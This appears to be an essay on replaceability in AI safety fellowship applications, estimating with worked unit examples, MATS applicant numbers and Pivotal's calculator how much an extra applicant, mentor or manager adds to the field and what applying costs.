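In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability* (2014), Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan asked how many extra jobs appear when one more person enters an occupation. The answer is about zero if a regulator or professional body fixes the number of positions, as with trainee barristers in Britain. It is between zero and one in an ordinary labor market, where a newcomer lowers wages very slightly and employers hire a little more. It is close to one where an employer hires everyone above a certain standard.

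Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* stressed this kind of "threshold hiring", citing the trading firm Jane Street as an example. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, replied that employers raise the threshold as more people enter a sector, which offsets part of the newcomer's contribution. In the same discussion, Todd estimated that each entrant usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. If fellowships responded that strongly, one more applicant would add between 0.16 and 0.34.

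The comparison with a labor market is loose, because a fellowship doesn't cut its stipend and expand when more people apply. Strong applicants are more likely to add places by helping organizers raise money or persuading a mentor to take a third fellow. One applicant will rarely have either effect. But O'Keeffe-O'Donovan notes that if a thousand extra workers would change employers' decisions, each has on average a thousandth of the combined effect.

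### What a mentor gives up

Suppose a mentor's own research is worth 40 units over the twelve weeks, and mentoring takes four hours of a 40-hour week. The mentor loses 4 units of research and makes room for 1.2 fellows worth a total of 7.2 units, so the net gain is 3.2. With three fellows and eight hours of mentoring a week, the fellows are worth 18 units and the mentor loses 8, so the net gain is 10.

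A mentor's value depends heavily on what the fellows would do otherwise. If a place adds only 2, the mentor with 1.2 fellows adds 2.4 and loses 4, so the field would be better off if the mentor did research instead. Neither calculation counts the benefit of fellows who later become mentors.

A volunteer mentor also adds places only if the program expands. A commenter on a MATS post about the 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 reported that 115 had applied for summer 2025. If the total number of fellows is fixed, a new volunteer displaces another mentor, and the gain is only the difference in value between the two.

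### What a long queue costs

The formula leaves out the time spent applying. If the newcomer's 2 units outside the fellowship are the value of twelve full-time weeks of independent research, or 480 hours, then spending 22 hours on a MATS application loses about 0.09 units, which nearly cancels the expected gain of 0.1. The loss is smaller if the hours come out of free time, and the gain is larger if a place improves someone's whole career.

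If all 2,203 applicants spent two hours on the first form and the 804 who reached the streams spent another 10 to 20 hours each, applicants spent between 12,000 and 20,000 hours in total, or six to ten working years, competing for 126 offers.

Reviewers' time is also valuable. An hour from the mentor in the example is worth 0.08. Fewer than a quarter of MATS applicants reached an interview or work test, so spending one such hour on each of them averages about 0.02 across all applicants. Reviewing more applicants of ordinary quality could still use up most of the value they add.

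*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that repeated rejections can also make people give up on AI safety. If one rejected applicant in twenty gave up work worth 2 units, the loss would be about 0.1 units per applicant, which would again cancel the gain. Nobody has measured this effect for fellowships, but narrowly missing an NIH grant did make scientists more likely to leave the NIH system.

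Some people don't apply at all. *Hiring* reports contact about once a week from someone who expected better candidates to apply or thought they would add too little. *Replaceability v. contextualized worthiness* blames replaceability arguments for much of the imposter syndrome and indecision among effective altruists. If someone worth 30 units has an even chance of getting in but doesn't apply, the field loses 11 units on average, as much as 110 ordinary applicants would add. A general warning about low acceptance rates may therefore do harm if it puts off a few unusually able people along with many others.

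Others put their careers on hold. *Stop applying and get to work* describes about seven months in which its author gave priority to job and fellowship applications and found it discouraging. Seven months is roughly two and a half fellowships, so at 2 units per twelve weeks, full-time independent work would have produced about 5 units. Commenters noted that people with children or student loans can't simply stop earning, and one recommended having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned.

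### What Pivotal's calculator measures

Pivotal has published a calculator to help people decide whether to apply. Its formula looks similar, but leaves out the displaced person:

value of applying = chance of acceptance × (stipend and benefits + intangible value − what you would earn or gain otherwise) + value of information − cost of applying

In one of the calculator's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting into a fellowship that offers £7,500 in money and benefits and £8,000 in intangible value. The student would give up £3,000 in part-time earnings, so a place is worth £12,500. Applying takes four hours, which cost £80 at £20 an hour, and the calculator adds £10 for what applicants learn from the process. The expected value of applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180, so the student should apply. It would stay positive down to a chance of about 0.6%.

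This is sensible advice for the student. But if the number of places is fixed, the stipend would otherwise have gone to somebody else, and the field gains only the difference between what the two people would contribute. A thousand students could each be right to apply even though most would add almost nothing to the field.

The intangible value includes the good that the applicant expects to do, which they can overestimate. An altruistic applicant who counts all 10 units of their work as their own contribution should count only 2 in the first example, or 8 if the place would otherwise have been empty.

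The calculator did lead to a change that helps both sides. Pivotal says it shortened its form because the calculator showed that time was a meaningful drawback of applying for many applicants. Most people should now need less than an hour for the main part and 15 to 30 minutes per mentor.

### How the answer differs by entrant

**A junior generalist researcher** is closest to the first example. Hundreds of similar people apply, the person they displace is nearly as good, and one more application adds perhaps 0.1 before costs. A junior generalist adds much more if they are exceptionally able or apply to a program with empty places.

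**An experienced manager** can add places instead of competing for them. Suppose a good manager would let an organization take on five more juniors, each worth 6 units more with a position than without one. The manager adds 30 units if the job would otherwise stay empty, or 12 if the next candidate would make room for three juniors. With a 10% chance of being hired, an application is worth 1.2 to 3 units, before counting what the managers would do elsewhere. This assumes that the organization has the money and that the juniors have few alternatives. 80,000 Hours thinks people who have managed and grown teams of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading organization, even with little direct experience of AI.

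**Someone who enters without a fellowship** displaces nobody. In the example, their independent work is worth 2 units, twenty times the expected gain from one application, and many people could do both. One adviser to major technology companies, whose work politicians had cited twice in parliament in a year, replied to *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* that every AI safety fellowship they had applied to had rejected them too. Bryce Robertson helped out competently as a volunteer for a while, then took over the organization that runs the AISafety.com resources.

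These are success stories. Many beginners working alone will produce less than 2 units, or will need help from the same busy people who mentor fellows. But someone who can't leave a job may still have time to contribute. Ten hours a week for a year is 520 hours, slightly more than twelve full-time weeks.
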